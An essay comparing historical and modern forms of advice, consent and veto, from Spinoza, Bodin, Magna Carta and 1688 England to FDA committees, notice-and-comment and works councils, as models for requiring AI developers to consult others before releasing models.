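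Spinoza is more generous to immigrants. Under 6.32, people born and brought up in the state by foreign parents can buy citizenship at a fixed price. If a corrupt officer sells it for less, Spinoza sees no harm, because he wants the number of citizens to grow. Residents who aren't listed on a roll have no vote on wars but must still contribute labour or taxes to them.

The premise at 7.4 implies that councillors will defend these people only when it serves their own interests. *Political Power and Depoliticised Acquiescence* (Field 2020) argues that Spinoza accepted exclusion more readily than his democratic admirers suppose. On her reading, he thought a state could be secure while shutting people out of politics, as long as they put up with it and the state didn't rule them by terror. Spinoza judges a constitution mainly by whether it brings security, so if Field is right, his test could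 miss a harm to people who never protest.

### The council or the armed citizens?

A king with friends in 100 clans could lawfully ignore the other 500, so something besides the voting rules has to restrain him. Spinoza relies on the citizens' weapons. At 7.11 he says the king will follow the majority because he fears the people, because he wants the loyalty of most of the armed citizens, or because he is public-spirited. Two of these three motives depend on the citizens being the army. Spinoza also forbids mercenaries, since a king with hired soldiers would court them and neglect everyone else. At 7.25 he says that the king's sword is really the will of the people, or of their stronger part.

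Scholars disagree about how much the council adds. In Antonio Negri's reading of Spinoza, the people's power comes before all institutions, and councils that check one another are only remedies for states that aren't yet democratic. Field (2015) describes and rejects this reading in *The state*. Alexandre Matheron traces the state to a crowd united by indignation, but *The Reasonable Republic* objects that Spinoza considered indignation necessarily evil.

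Field replies to Negri that a population has power only to the extent that something holds it together, and that institutions do much to keep it together.

MacMillan reports in *On Sandra Leonie Field* that Field also applies this to modern protest. A mass movement may keep a government honest, but she thinks it is too brief and too far outside institutions to count as popular power itself. Edwin Curley, who translated the treatise, thinks Spinoza is seeking a balance in which the king has enough power to keep order but not enough to take away the citizens' freedom.

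Field's reading fits the monarchy better than Negri's does. Armed citizens can punish a king only if they know what he has done, and at 7.27 Spinoza says that ordinary people judge badly because their rulers conduct business in secret. In his design, the king must announce his choice to councillors from every clan, who know how the vote went and soon return to private life. Spinoza concedes at 7.29 that such a state can hardly keep its plans secret from its enemies, but he considers this a lesser harm than tyranny. The council can expose a king who ignores the majority but can't stop him, so the citizens still need the strength to resist him.

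Spinoza admits that no state ever had all the features of his design, and warns at 7.26 that it suits only a free people setting up a monarchy for themselves. His nearest example is Aragon, where a council called the Seventeen could overturn the king's judgements. One king used bribes and promises to end his subjects' older right to depose kings, but they kept the right to take up arms against a ruler who attacked their liberties. When Ferdinand the Catholic inherited Aragon, his Castilian advisers urged him to abolish its liberties. He refused, saying that the kingdom would be stable as long as neither king nor subjects outweighed the other. Later kings were far stronger than their Aragonese subjects, and Philip II crushed the Aragonese. Philip III supposedly restored the old arrangements, but Spinoza writes that the Aragonese were left with only the "empty forms of liberty".

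## Advice, consent and veto

Under most arrangements, a developer preparing a release might have to notify another body, hear its views, respond with reasons, or get its agreement. Spinoza described a more complicated arrangement, in which a king could choose only among the opinions his council sent him. This gave the council more power than an adviser but not a full veto.

### From notice to consent

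| Duty | What the developer must do before release | If the other body stays silent | If it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the body what it plans | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Hear | Wait for the body's opinion and consider it | Release goes ahead after the wait | Release goes ahead |
| Answer | Explain in writing why it accepts or rejects the opinion | Release goes ahead after the wait | Release goes ahead once the developer has answered |
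| Face a veto | Wait until the time for objections runs out | Release goes ahead after the wait | Release stops |
| Obtain consent | Get the body's agreement | Release stops | Release stops |

Consultation requires a decision-maker to hear another party's views, and may also require a reply. Anthropic's Trust had the right to be consulted on changes to the company's 2024 safety policy.

A veto and a consent rule differ only when the other body does nothing. An agency with too few staff will miss most of its deadlines, so most releases will go ahead unexamined if it has a veto, and will wait if the law requires its consent.

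### A council that cannot command

Jean Bodin, in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), defends a council that only advises. Bodin, a French lawyer writing during his country's religious wars, thought only an undivided sovereign could end them. He denies councillors any power to command, because if they could carry out their own advice, they would be the real rulers. He thinks the king should listen to them all and follow the wiser ones, even if they are in the minority.

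Bodin still wants the king to take advice in small matters as well as great ones, partly because people respect and obey a law more readily when they know it came from good counsel. If the king openly overrides his council, the people learn to despise the law and then the magistrates, and finally they rebel. Bodin's example is Hieronymus, a king of Sicily who refused to consult his council and lost his throne and his life.

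Spinoza wants a council of hundreds or thousands, but Bodin wants a small one whose members have the rare qualities the job requires. He thinks large councils leak secrets, encourage factions and take too long to agree. He also reports the objection that the king picks the councillors, and a foolish king will pick badly and won't recognise good advice. Bodin replies only that people must obey whatever king God sends them, so good advice is the best they can hope for. The same problem arises when a chief executive appoints his own safety advisers, though a legislature could give that power to someone else.

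In December 1576 Bodin sat in the Estates-General at Blois, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that could petition for laws but not make them. He argued against reopening the war with the Protestants. He also successfully opposed selling royal land to pay for it, and lost the king's favour as a result. The Crown later based a major ordinance on the assembly's recommendations. Petitions could therefore shape the law, but an adviser whose career depended on the king took a risk by opposing him.

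### Common counsel in Magna Carta

Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced King John of England to grant in 1215, set a stricter rule for certain taxes. Clause 12 barred the king from imposing a scutage or an aid without the "common counsel" of the kingdom. A scutage was money a landholder paid in place of military service, and an aid was a contribution a lord demanded from his dependants. The king could still take a reasonable aid without common counsel to pay his own ransom, to knight his eldest son, or to marry off his eldest daughter once.

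Clause 14 required the king to write individually to the archbishops, bishops, abbots, earls and greater barons, and to use his sheriffs to summon everyone else who held land directly from him. He had to give at least 40 days' notice and state the day, the place and the reason. The meeting would then go ahead on the advice of those who came. That last rule stopped absent barons from refusing to pay and stopped John from delaying a meeting until he had packed it with supporters.

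Historians disagree about whether "common counsel" gave the barons a right to refuse. The Magna Carta Project argues in its commentary on the charter that the phrase meant a process of discussion, advice and consent, though at least one historian doubts that counsel implied consent. Great landholders expected the king to ask for their advice and heed it, so being consulted could, in practice, come close to having a right to refuse.

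Before the charter, kings could sometimes raise money without asking for consent. In 1197 Richard I asked a council at Oxford for money to keep knights in Normandy, and the bishop of Lincoln's opposition defeated the plan. The next year Richard took a land tax, apparently without debate. John won grudging consent in 1207 for the heaviest tax of his reign, which raised about £60,000, and then returned to scutages, which he could impose alone. He took 11 scutages in 17 years, while his father had taken seven in 34. The barons therefore had good reason to put scutages and aids under one rule. A duty to consult before selling a model should likewise cover use inside the firm, or a developer could avoid consultation by keeping its most dangerous model for its own research.

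Clause 12 was law for little more than a year. The charter's first reissue, in November 1216, set it aside for further discussion, and it never returned in full. John's successors still took aids only with the magnates' consent. The Magna Carta Project suggests that people felt the need for consent so strongly that nobody had to write it down.

### How advice can bind

The simplest way advice can change a decision is by giving the decision-maker new information. A duty to seek advice can also restrain a decision-maker who doesn't intend to listen.

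One reason is that people need time to confer and prepare objections. The barons had forty days. Outsiders had almost no chance to do this in the two days between OpenAI's risk announcement for GPT-6 Astra and the start of the model's release.

The duty also alerts people with power of their own. Sheriffs probably read out John's general summons in the county courts. The Magna Carta Project notes that lesser landholders could then lobby their superiors before the meeting, and that knowing its purpose helped them decide whether to attend.

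In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described a modern version of this. A legislature can supervise officials through "police patrols", inspecting samples of their work for trouble. Or it can set up "fire alarms", rules that let affected people find out what officials are doing and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because they take legislators less time and direct their attention to problems that voters care about.

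An alarm can work better, as an invented example shows. Suppose a regulator can examine only five of a year's 100 releases, two of which are dangerous. If it picks five at random, it has a 5% chance of examining any particular dangerous release. Now suppose developers must announce releases in advance, and outsiders complain about 80% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the safe ones. The regulator will receive between four and five complaints on average. It can usually examine them all, so it will catch nearly 80% of the dangerous releases.

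Alarms work only for dangers that someone outside can recognise. A bank may notice that a new model is good at breaking into its systems, but the future victims of an engineered disease don't know they have reason to complain. An organised industry can also raise an alarm more easily than millions of people who each face a small risk.

McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast applied this reasoning in 1987 to the procedures that American agencies must follow. If an agency has to announce its plans, take comments and base its decision on a public record, it can't easily surprise Congress with a finished decision. People who would lose from the plan have time to warn legislators, who can still change the law or cut the agency's budget. Congress can also use procedure to favour one side, for instance by deciding who carries the burden of proof. Requiring a developer to show that its model is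 safe will stop many releases that would go ahead if critics had to show that the model was dangerous, even if critics have the same right to speak under both rules.

Finally, consultation creates a record of the advice a developer ignored. In the running example, releasing the model gains the developer $1bn but carries a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster happens and a court finds the developer negligent, it loses all $200bn of its assets. Its expected loss is therefore $2bn multiplied by the chance that a court would find it negligent after a disaster. If that chance is 20%, the expected loss is $0.4bn, and the developer releases the model. If the developer has rejected a detailed written warning, victims will find negligence easier to prove. If this raises the chance to 80%, the expected loss is $1.6bn, and the developer withholds the model.

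This also gives a careless developer a reason not to ask for advice, since a warning could later help the victims in court. Voluntary consultation is therefore likely to attract the developers that need it least.

### What an interested adviser can reveal

Advisers often want a particular result. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more, has somewhat different aims, and can say anything without penalty. They find that the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, correct mistakes in the proof but confirm the theorem.

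In a simple version, ω is the share of potential users the regulator would allow to access a model if it knew all the facts, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows ω but wants the share to be ω + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share it wants and the share the regulator allows.

The developer can't credibly report the exact number. With b at 0.1, a regulator that believed every report would give it a reason to add 0.1. But the developer may be able to say truthfully whether ω is "low" or "high". Let t be the dividing line. After hearing "low", the regulator knows only that ω lies between 0 and t, so it allows the middle of that range, t/2. After hearing "high", it allows (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly on the line must find the two equally good, so the share it wants, t + b, has to be halfway between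 them:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, or t = ½ − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the regulator allows 15% of users after "low" and 65% after "high". A developer that knows ω is 0.2 wants 30%. It prefers 15% to 65%, so it truthfully says "low". If ω is 0.4, the developer wants 50% and truthfully says "high".

If the line were at 0.5 instead, the regulator would allow 25% or 75%. A developer at 0.45 would want 55% and would lie to get 75%. When b reaches 0.25, the formula puts the line at zero. If the line were anywhere above zero, developers just below it would say "high", so the regulator would learn nothing.

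A smaller bias, b, allows more messages. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the condition that N different messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives the general rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it.

| Developer's bias | Most messages possible | Cut in the regulator's expected loss, compared with no advice |
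|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1, which reveals nothing | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |

These are upper limits. Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that another outcome is always possible, in which the adviser babbles and the decision-maker ignores him.

Dean also reverses the bias, so that the decision-maker wants 0.1 more than the adviser, as when a cautious safety panel advises an eager developer. The line then falls at 0.7 instead of 0.3. The panel says "low" for anything from 0 to 0.7 and "high" only above that, so its warnings are vague. A warning from an adviser who favours release is more precise, because it means ω is below 0.3. A developer could therefore learn more about serious dangers from a worried adviser who usually favours release than from people who always call for caution.

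Talk can achieve much more when nobody gains from lying. In another of Dean's examples, villagers catch something only if they all go hunting. Each villager alone knows how much effort hunting would take him, and for some the effort may outweigh the benefit. Without talking, nobody hunts. If they each announce "yes" or "no" first, they hunt whenever everyone says "yes", and no villager can do better by lying. Developers discussing a joint pause would be in the same position only if none of them wanted to carry on while the others stopped.

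A long relationship can also make an interested adviser more honest. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that if both sides are patient enough, the adviser can reveal the exact truth in return for a decision that moves less than halfway towards what he wants. If the adviser's bias is 0.1, the decision-maker's average loss would be less than 0.0025, compared with 0.031 in a single exchange where the adviser sends one of two possible messages. If the adviser broke the arrangement, the decision-maker would refuse to go above a fixed ceiling, whatever the adviser reported. Frontier developers release models often enough to have such a relationship with a regulator, but the regulator might wait years to find out whether reports about rare harms were honest.

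### Consent as a promise: England after 1688

A consent rule can stop a decision-maker who understands the danger and wants to go ahead, which even perfect advice can't do. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 to argue that a ruler may also gain from such a rule, because people will trust promises that he can't break alone.

The argument has six premises:

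1. People lend and invest less if a ruler can change the terms afterwards.
2. Concern for his reputation won't always stop him. A ruler who may lose his throne in a war cares little about whether anyone will lend to him in ten years.
3. A ruler who needs someone else's consent to change the terms can make a more believable promise.
4. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect.
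5. Both sides had reasons to keep the bargain. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, and it now offered William enough tax revenue to fight France.
6. Parliament couldn't easily start abusing property itself, because handing out favours at public expense now required the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts.

If all six hold, lenders should have offered the government more money on better terms.

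North and Weingast give plenty of evidence that earlier kings broke their word. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, and then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% without the lenders' agreement and repaid them only in 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, then sold so many that the price fell to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. Judges offered little protection because the king could and did dismiss them.

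Government debt rose from about £1m in 1688 to £16.7m in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. In 1694 the government invited investors to subscribe to a new £1.2m loan and form the Bank of England. They took up a third of the loan on the first day and the rest within about two weeks. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% by 1731. North and Weingast point out that such a large increase in borrowing would normally raise interest rates, and they conclude from the fall that lenders had become much more confident of repayment.

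### What the critics found

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because lenders were still charging 14% five years after the Revolution, and the rate took almost four more decades to reach 3%. Parliament's new powers may have encouraged lending, but lenders evidently didn't trust them at once.

The economic historian Gregory Clark looked for a break in interest rates after 1688 and found none, according to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*. This suggests that property and creditors' rights were secure long before Parliament gained its new powers. In a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh find that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders demand because the government might not pay, stayed high for decades after the Revolution and even increased. For much of the eighteenth century, British interest rates rose and fell with wars and political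 instability.

The amount of debt is the best reply to both objections. A government that owes sixteen times as much would normally look much less safe, so a steady interest rate could hide a large gain in trust. War could also raise the premium even if a consent rule had lowered it by several points, because a government that loses a war may be unable to pay even if its promise was sincere. But the volume of debt does not prove that the consent rule caused it. Parliament also voted new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan, and lenders may have trusted the government mainly because of that revenue.

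Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, also replies to critics who had argued that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688. He argues that a different set of reforms from the one North and Weingast emphasise was revolutionary, even though some of these reforms had precedents. His reply defends the importance of 1688 but weakens the case for the particular rules in North and Weingast's argument.

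David Stasavage's objection is the most useful for designing a consent rule. He uses interest rates on government debt in eighteenth-century England and France to argue that the number of vetoes poorly predicts whether lenders will trust a government. One veto may be enough if people with an interest in repayment hold it, and several may fail if one group controls them all or if their holders trade votes on different issues. In England, the Whig party depended on commercial interests, and North and Weingast themselves describe the Bank of England as a strong instrument of that party. Whigs in Parliament therefore had their own reasons to insist on repayment.

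A company's promise works in the same way. If Anthropic needed its Trust's consent to loosen a safety rule, the trustees would have no financial reason to agree, but they would lose no more than anyone else if they agreed too easily. Parliament included lenders who risked their own money, so a closer match would be a body that included people who would suffer from a bad release.

William also had an incentive to accept the English bargain, because he needed money and lenders could refuse to provide it. The people whom a release endangers usually have nothing the developer needs, so the developer gains little by accepting their veto. That would change if insurers charged less for models released with their consent, or if rivals agreed to slow down in return. Otherwise, the law would have to impose the consent rule.

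### The price of a veto

A veto can also make the decision-maker behave worse. Under the early Stuarts, Parliament refused to grant taxes unless the king accepted limits on his power, and he often dissolved it instead. North and Weingast observe that the lack of money drove him to look harder for other sources, such as forced loans and the sale of monopolies. Deadlock restrained the king only where he had no other way to raise money. After 1688, Parliament closed off many of those other sources and gave the Crown enough revenue.

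Each additional veto stops more bad decisions and more good ones. Suppose developers propose two kinds of release equally often. One has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster in the running example and is worth $2.5bn to society, while the other has a 1% chance and costs society $2bn. Each reviewing body judges independently, approving 90% of the safer models and 30% of the more dangerous ones.

| Bodies that must all agree | Safer models released | More dangerous models released | Average value to society per proposal |
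|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $0.25bn |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | $0.83bn |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | $0.92bn |
| 3 | 73% | 3% | $0.88bn |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | $0.74bn |

Two bodies with veto power do best here, and adding a third blocks more good than harm. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic body decides for all of them. If the bodies rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding another will block less good and less harm.

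Veto-holders can also sell their agreement. According to The Magna Carta Project, medieval councils often gave important men a chance to negotiate gifts and rewards in return for supporting a tax. A developer that expects to earn $1bn from a release would pay up to that amount for permission. A regional government might agree if the developer built a data centre in its region, whatever the risk to people elsewhere. If five bodies each demanded a benefit worth $250m, the total would be $1.25bn, and the developer would abandon even a safe model that all five wanted.

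In their sixth premise, North and Weingast expect several vetoes to make favours rarer, since each favour needs everyone's approval. This holds for a single favour, but if five veto-holders each want something, they can approve all five favours as a package and leave the public worse off. Requiring each veto-holder to publish its reasons and judge only the safety of the release would make such trades harder to arrange, though not impossible.

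### Who writes the proposal

A body that can only approve or reject a proposed release may get little from its veto. Suppose it thinks 30% of potential users should have a new model, and nobody has it yet. The developer wants as many users as possible and proposes 59%. The body approves, because 59% is slightly closer to 30% than zero is, but it ends up almost as badly off as if it had blocked the release. If it could amend the proposal, it would choose 30%.

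The outcome also depends on what happens after a refusal. If 20% of users already have the model, the body with the veto loses less by refusing and will accept a release to no more than 40% of users. A staged release can therefore strengthen the body's position if refusal leaves the model at its current stage. If the developer would respond to a refusal by releasing the model anyway with weaker safeguards, the body will have to accept almost any proposal.

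Under the English settlement, only the Crown could propose spending, and only Parliament could authorise it, for the purposes the Crown had proposed. North and Weingast see this as a limit on Parliament, whose members could not vote money for their own projects. The arrangement also let the Crown choose which proposals Parliament would vote on. A developer has the same advantage over a reviewing body if it decides which model to submit, when, and with what safeguards.

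The person who controls the information may not need to control the agenda. In 1200 King John was trying to raise 20,000 marks and had been harassing the Cistercian monks, who had offered him too little. Their abbots came to Lincoln to beg for mercy. According to the Magna Carta Project, they followed John and the magnates into his chamber after mass, expecting a discussion. John went into a closet with two or three advisers, then came out and talked privately with the archbishop of Canterbury while the abbots stood and waited. Most of the magnates were present but had no part in the deliberation.

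A reviewing body that sees only the developer's own test report is in a similar position. In Crawford and Sobel's model, if the developer's bias is 0.25 or more, the body learns nothing from the developer's unsupported claims, so it has to use its veto blindly. Soon after the Revolution, Parliament gained the right to audit government spending for the first time. The equivalent for a body reviewing a release would be the right to run its own tests on the model and to question the staff who built it.

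## What compulsory consultation has changed: evidence from four fields

In theory, a duty to consult restrains a decision-maker most when the people it must consult have enough time, good information and some way to cause trouble if it ignores them. Governments have for decades required consultation in regulation, drug approval, corporate governance and environmental permitting. The people consulted rarely have a veto, so the evidence gives some idea of what would change if the law required AI developers to consult others but not to follow their advice.

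| Field | Whom the decision-maker must hear | When | What those people see | What backs the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Anyone who sends a comment | Between the draft rule and the final one | The draft and the agency's reasons for it | A court can strike down the rule |
| US drug approvals | A panel of outside experts, unless the agency explains in writing why it didn't ask one | After the clinical trials, before approval | Trial results and the agency's own analysis | Mainly publicity, since the panel's vote isn't binding |
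| German and Finnish companies | Workers' representatives on the board or, in some Finnish firms, on an advisory council | During the board's or council's discussions | Information that management shares with the board or council | Seats, though usually too few to win a vote |
| Dutch companies | An elected works council | While its advice can still affect the decision | The reasons for the decision and its likely effects on staff | A court can order the company to withdraw the decision |
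| US environmental review | Other agencies and the public | Before an agency builds or permits a project | A study of the project's effects and the alternatives | A court can halt the project until the agency repeats the study |

### Comments on American rules

An American agency that wants to issue a binding rule, such as a limit on factory emissions, usually has to publish a draft and invite written comments from anyone. This procedure, known as notice and comment, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The comment period typically lasts 30 to 60 days. The agency has to answer significant objections when it publishes the final rule. It doesn't have to accept them, but people harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency skipped a step or ignored a serious point.

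Murphy (2012) likens these rights to hammers that potential litigants can use on an agency, and expects companies to use them more forcefully than public interest groups do. A company will pay for lawyers, scientists and lobbyists to fight a rule that threatens its profits.

In an early study of 11 rules, the political scientist Marissa Golden (1998) found that agencies usually kept the core of their proposals after receiving comments and did not consistently favour business. Yackee and Yackee (2006) used a larger sample of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, with almost 1,700 comments. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule regulated more or less than the draft. Agencies moved towards what business commenters wanted, while other commenters had no comparable influence. Business also had more influence when it supplied a larger share of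 the comments.

A separate analysis, *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Yackee, 2006), found that agencies often change rules in the direction interest groups ask for. These studies each cover a few dozen rules at most, mainly ones that got little press attention, so they don't reliably show how often federal rules in general change.

The business result is a correlation, and part of it may be harmless. A manufacturer might persuade an agency by correctly pointing out that the draft requires equipment nobody makes. But connections seem to matter as well as expertise. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) analysed about 2,000 comments and argue that groups that employ former agency officials as lobbyists do exceptionally well. Smaller groups may be able to compensate by finding allies. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Dwidar reports that coalitions of different kinds of organisations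 succeed in changing policy.

Much of the lobbying happens before the public sees a draft. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) examines private conversations in which lobbyists try to shape a proposal or keep an issue off the agenda. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters) studied the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on toxic air pollutants and found that industry dominated this early stage. If industry has already got what it wanted, the rule may barely change after the comment period, and a researcher who compares only the draft and the final version will miss industry's influence.

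Rachel Potter argues in a Niskanen Center interview that agency officials use their freedom over procedure to protect the rules they want, for example by choosing when to invite comments and for how long.

Critics say compulsory consultation takes too much time. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues that court-enforced notice and comment always causes significant delay, though it acknowledges that several scholars doubt this.

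If AI developers had to invite comments on a release, the best-funded comments would probably come from rivals and large customers. A rival may want a delay and a customer such as a bank may want early access, but neither has much reason to write about harm to third parties.

### Drug advisory committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. Before deciding, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote. Most members are doctors and scientists, and some represent patients, consumers or industry. The committees normally meet in public, and their meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. Federal law requires the FDA either to refer a new drug to a committee before approving it or to explain in writing why it did not, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group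 Public Citizen.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues collected the minutes of all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare (88%).

When the FDA departs from a vote on a new drug, the direction depends on when one looks.

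| The FDA's departure from the vote | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| It had not approved a drug the committee supported | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| It had approved a drug the committee opposed | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, almost three quarters of the departures made the FDA stricter than its advisers. By November 2022, four fifths made it more lenient. (The second column leaves out eight votes that committees later replaced with new ones.) This helps explain why *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) seems to contradict Daval and colleagues. It covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, on medical devices as well as drugs, and follows each decision for only a year. The FDA departed from the vote 22% of the time, and in 75% of those cases it was stricter.

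A negative vote therefore often delays a drug without stopping it. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA rarely asked a committee to review it. In all eight cases where a committee voted a second time, it supported the drug and the FDA approved it.

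It's hard to know how much of the 88% agreement comes from the committees' influence. Committees supported 71% of the new drugs in the comparison, and the FDA had approved 78% by November 2022. If votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still agree about 62% of the time. The agreement above that level could mean that committees persuade the FDA, or that both reach the same conclusion from the same trials. Daval and colleagues add a third possibility, that the FDA arranges meetings to get the answer it wants.

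The FDA has some scope to do that through its choice of members. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (2024) that about half the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary, invited for their expertise on the product. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's action 88% of the time, compared with 81% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they disagreed with the FDA, though, temporary members were more likely than permanent members to have favoured putting the product on the market or keeping it there.

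The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Its drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA had to explain in writing each time it did not consult a committee, but this requirement evidently did little to prevent the decline.

In 2025 the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings and went against the vote after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs the committees had opposed and rejected one they had supported. Seven meetings are too few to show a trend, but the official then in charge of drug reviews also said he wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs because he considered them unnecessary work. He later appeared to retract this. No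 committee considered a drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to Manalac's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (2026).

Meetings became more frequent after the FDA's leadership changed in the spring of 2026. In July one committee voted 10–3 for Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had already rejected twice. The staff reviewers wanted to reject it again. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that a senior official overruled them in August, and that the committee's vote weighed heavily in the decision. This is unusually direct evidence that a vote can influence an agency's decision, although the official may have already wanted to approve the drug and used the vote as justification.

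The day before the Replimune vote, the same committee had voted 9–3 against a muscular dystrophy treatment from Capricor, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. The FDA had not announced a decision by mid-November. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members, including consumer representatives, which suggests it plans to keep using the committees. Over 16 years, the number of meetings has depended more on who ran the FDA and how much they valued outside advice than on the legal duty to refer drugs.

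### Workers in the boardroom

Research on companies gives better evidence of cause and effect, because changes in the law sometimes create two groups of otherwise similar firms.

Germany used to require its stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In August 1994 it dropped this requirement for new smaller corporations but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared firms founded before and after the change. As a check, it looked for the same difference among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

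The study found that firms with workers on the board had long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger, while wages and workers' share of the firm's income were no different. Economists had long worried that giving workers power would reduce investment, because workers could demand higher pay once a company had bought expensive machinery. Worker directors held only a third of the seats, so they could argue for an investment but couldn't force it through.

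The Finnish reform of 1991 was closer to consultation. It gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on the board or an advisory council, mainly to improve communication with management. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, measured how firms above the threshold changed after the reform and subtracted the change in firms below it. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general fall in demand.

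Worker representation raised output per worker. It also reduced dismissals during Finland's severe recession, but had no effect on how many workers quit. In a 2024 version of the study, Harju and colleagues report at most small improvements in other measures of job quality. They conclude that representation works mostly by helping managers and workers share information. Managers can fix problems they hear about from the factory floor, and workers who see the accounts may find it easier to accept a hard decision.

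The comparison is convincing only if larger and smaller firms would otherwise have developed in the same way, which is a strong assumption during a deep recession. There are also few other studies to compare it with. VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance* explains that such reforms seldom create suitable comparison groups.

The researchers did not measure harm to people outside the firm in either country. Workers and owners both benefit from higher productivity, so a board can gain by listening to its workers even if they have no power over it. But workers may also gain from a release that earns the firm money and endangers strangers. In the running example, employees who owned 5% of the developer would share $50m of the $1bn. They might well warn the board about a fault in the model, but they would not necessarily want the board to give up the sale.

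Dutch works councils have a stronger legal position. A company with at least 50 employees must have a council elected by its staff, and must ask for the council's advice on major decisions such as a takeover, a large investment or the closure of a plant. It must ask early enough for the advice to make a real difference, and explain the reasons for the decision and its consequences for staff. If the company rejects the advice, it must say why and wait a month before acting.

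During that month the council can take the company to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam. The court asks whether the company could reasonably have reached its decision after weighing the interests involved. If not, it can order the company to withdraw the decision and reverse its effects. For some staff policies, such as working hours, the company needs the council's consent or a judge's permission.

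Under the Dutch procedure, a body that advised against a release would have a month to go to court, and a judge would review the developer's reasoning as well as its paperwork. We can't tell from the German and Finnish results how much this right would add. Dutch employers differ from Finnish ones in many other ways, and a council with a strong case may win concessions without going to court.

### Environmental impact statements

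The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement that also considers alternatives. Other agencies and the public can comment. The law doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option, but opponents can sue if the study is inadequate, and a court can stop the project until the agency corrects the study.

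*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), covers 1,903 environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2024. It measures the time from the announcement that a statement is coming to its final version.

| When agencies finished the statement | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
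| Median time | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Share finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% |

In 2024 alone, the median was 2.2 years. These figures include pauses, some of them unrelated to the review, such as when the applicant ran out of money or changed its plans. The average is higher than the median because a few reviews take much longer, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years. For earlier projects, CEQ (2020) found an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5, counting to the agency's formal decision.

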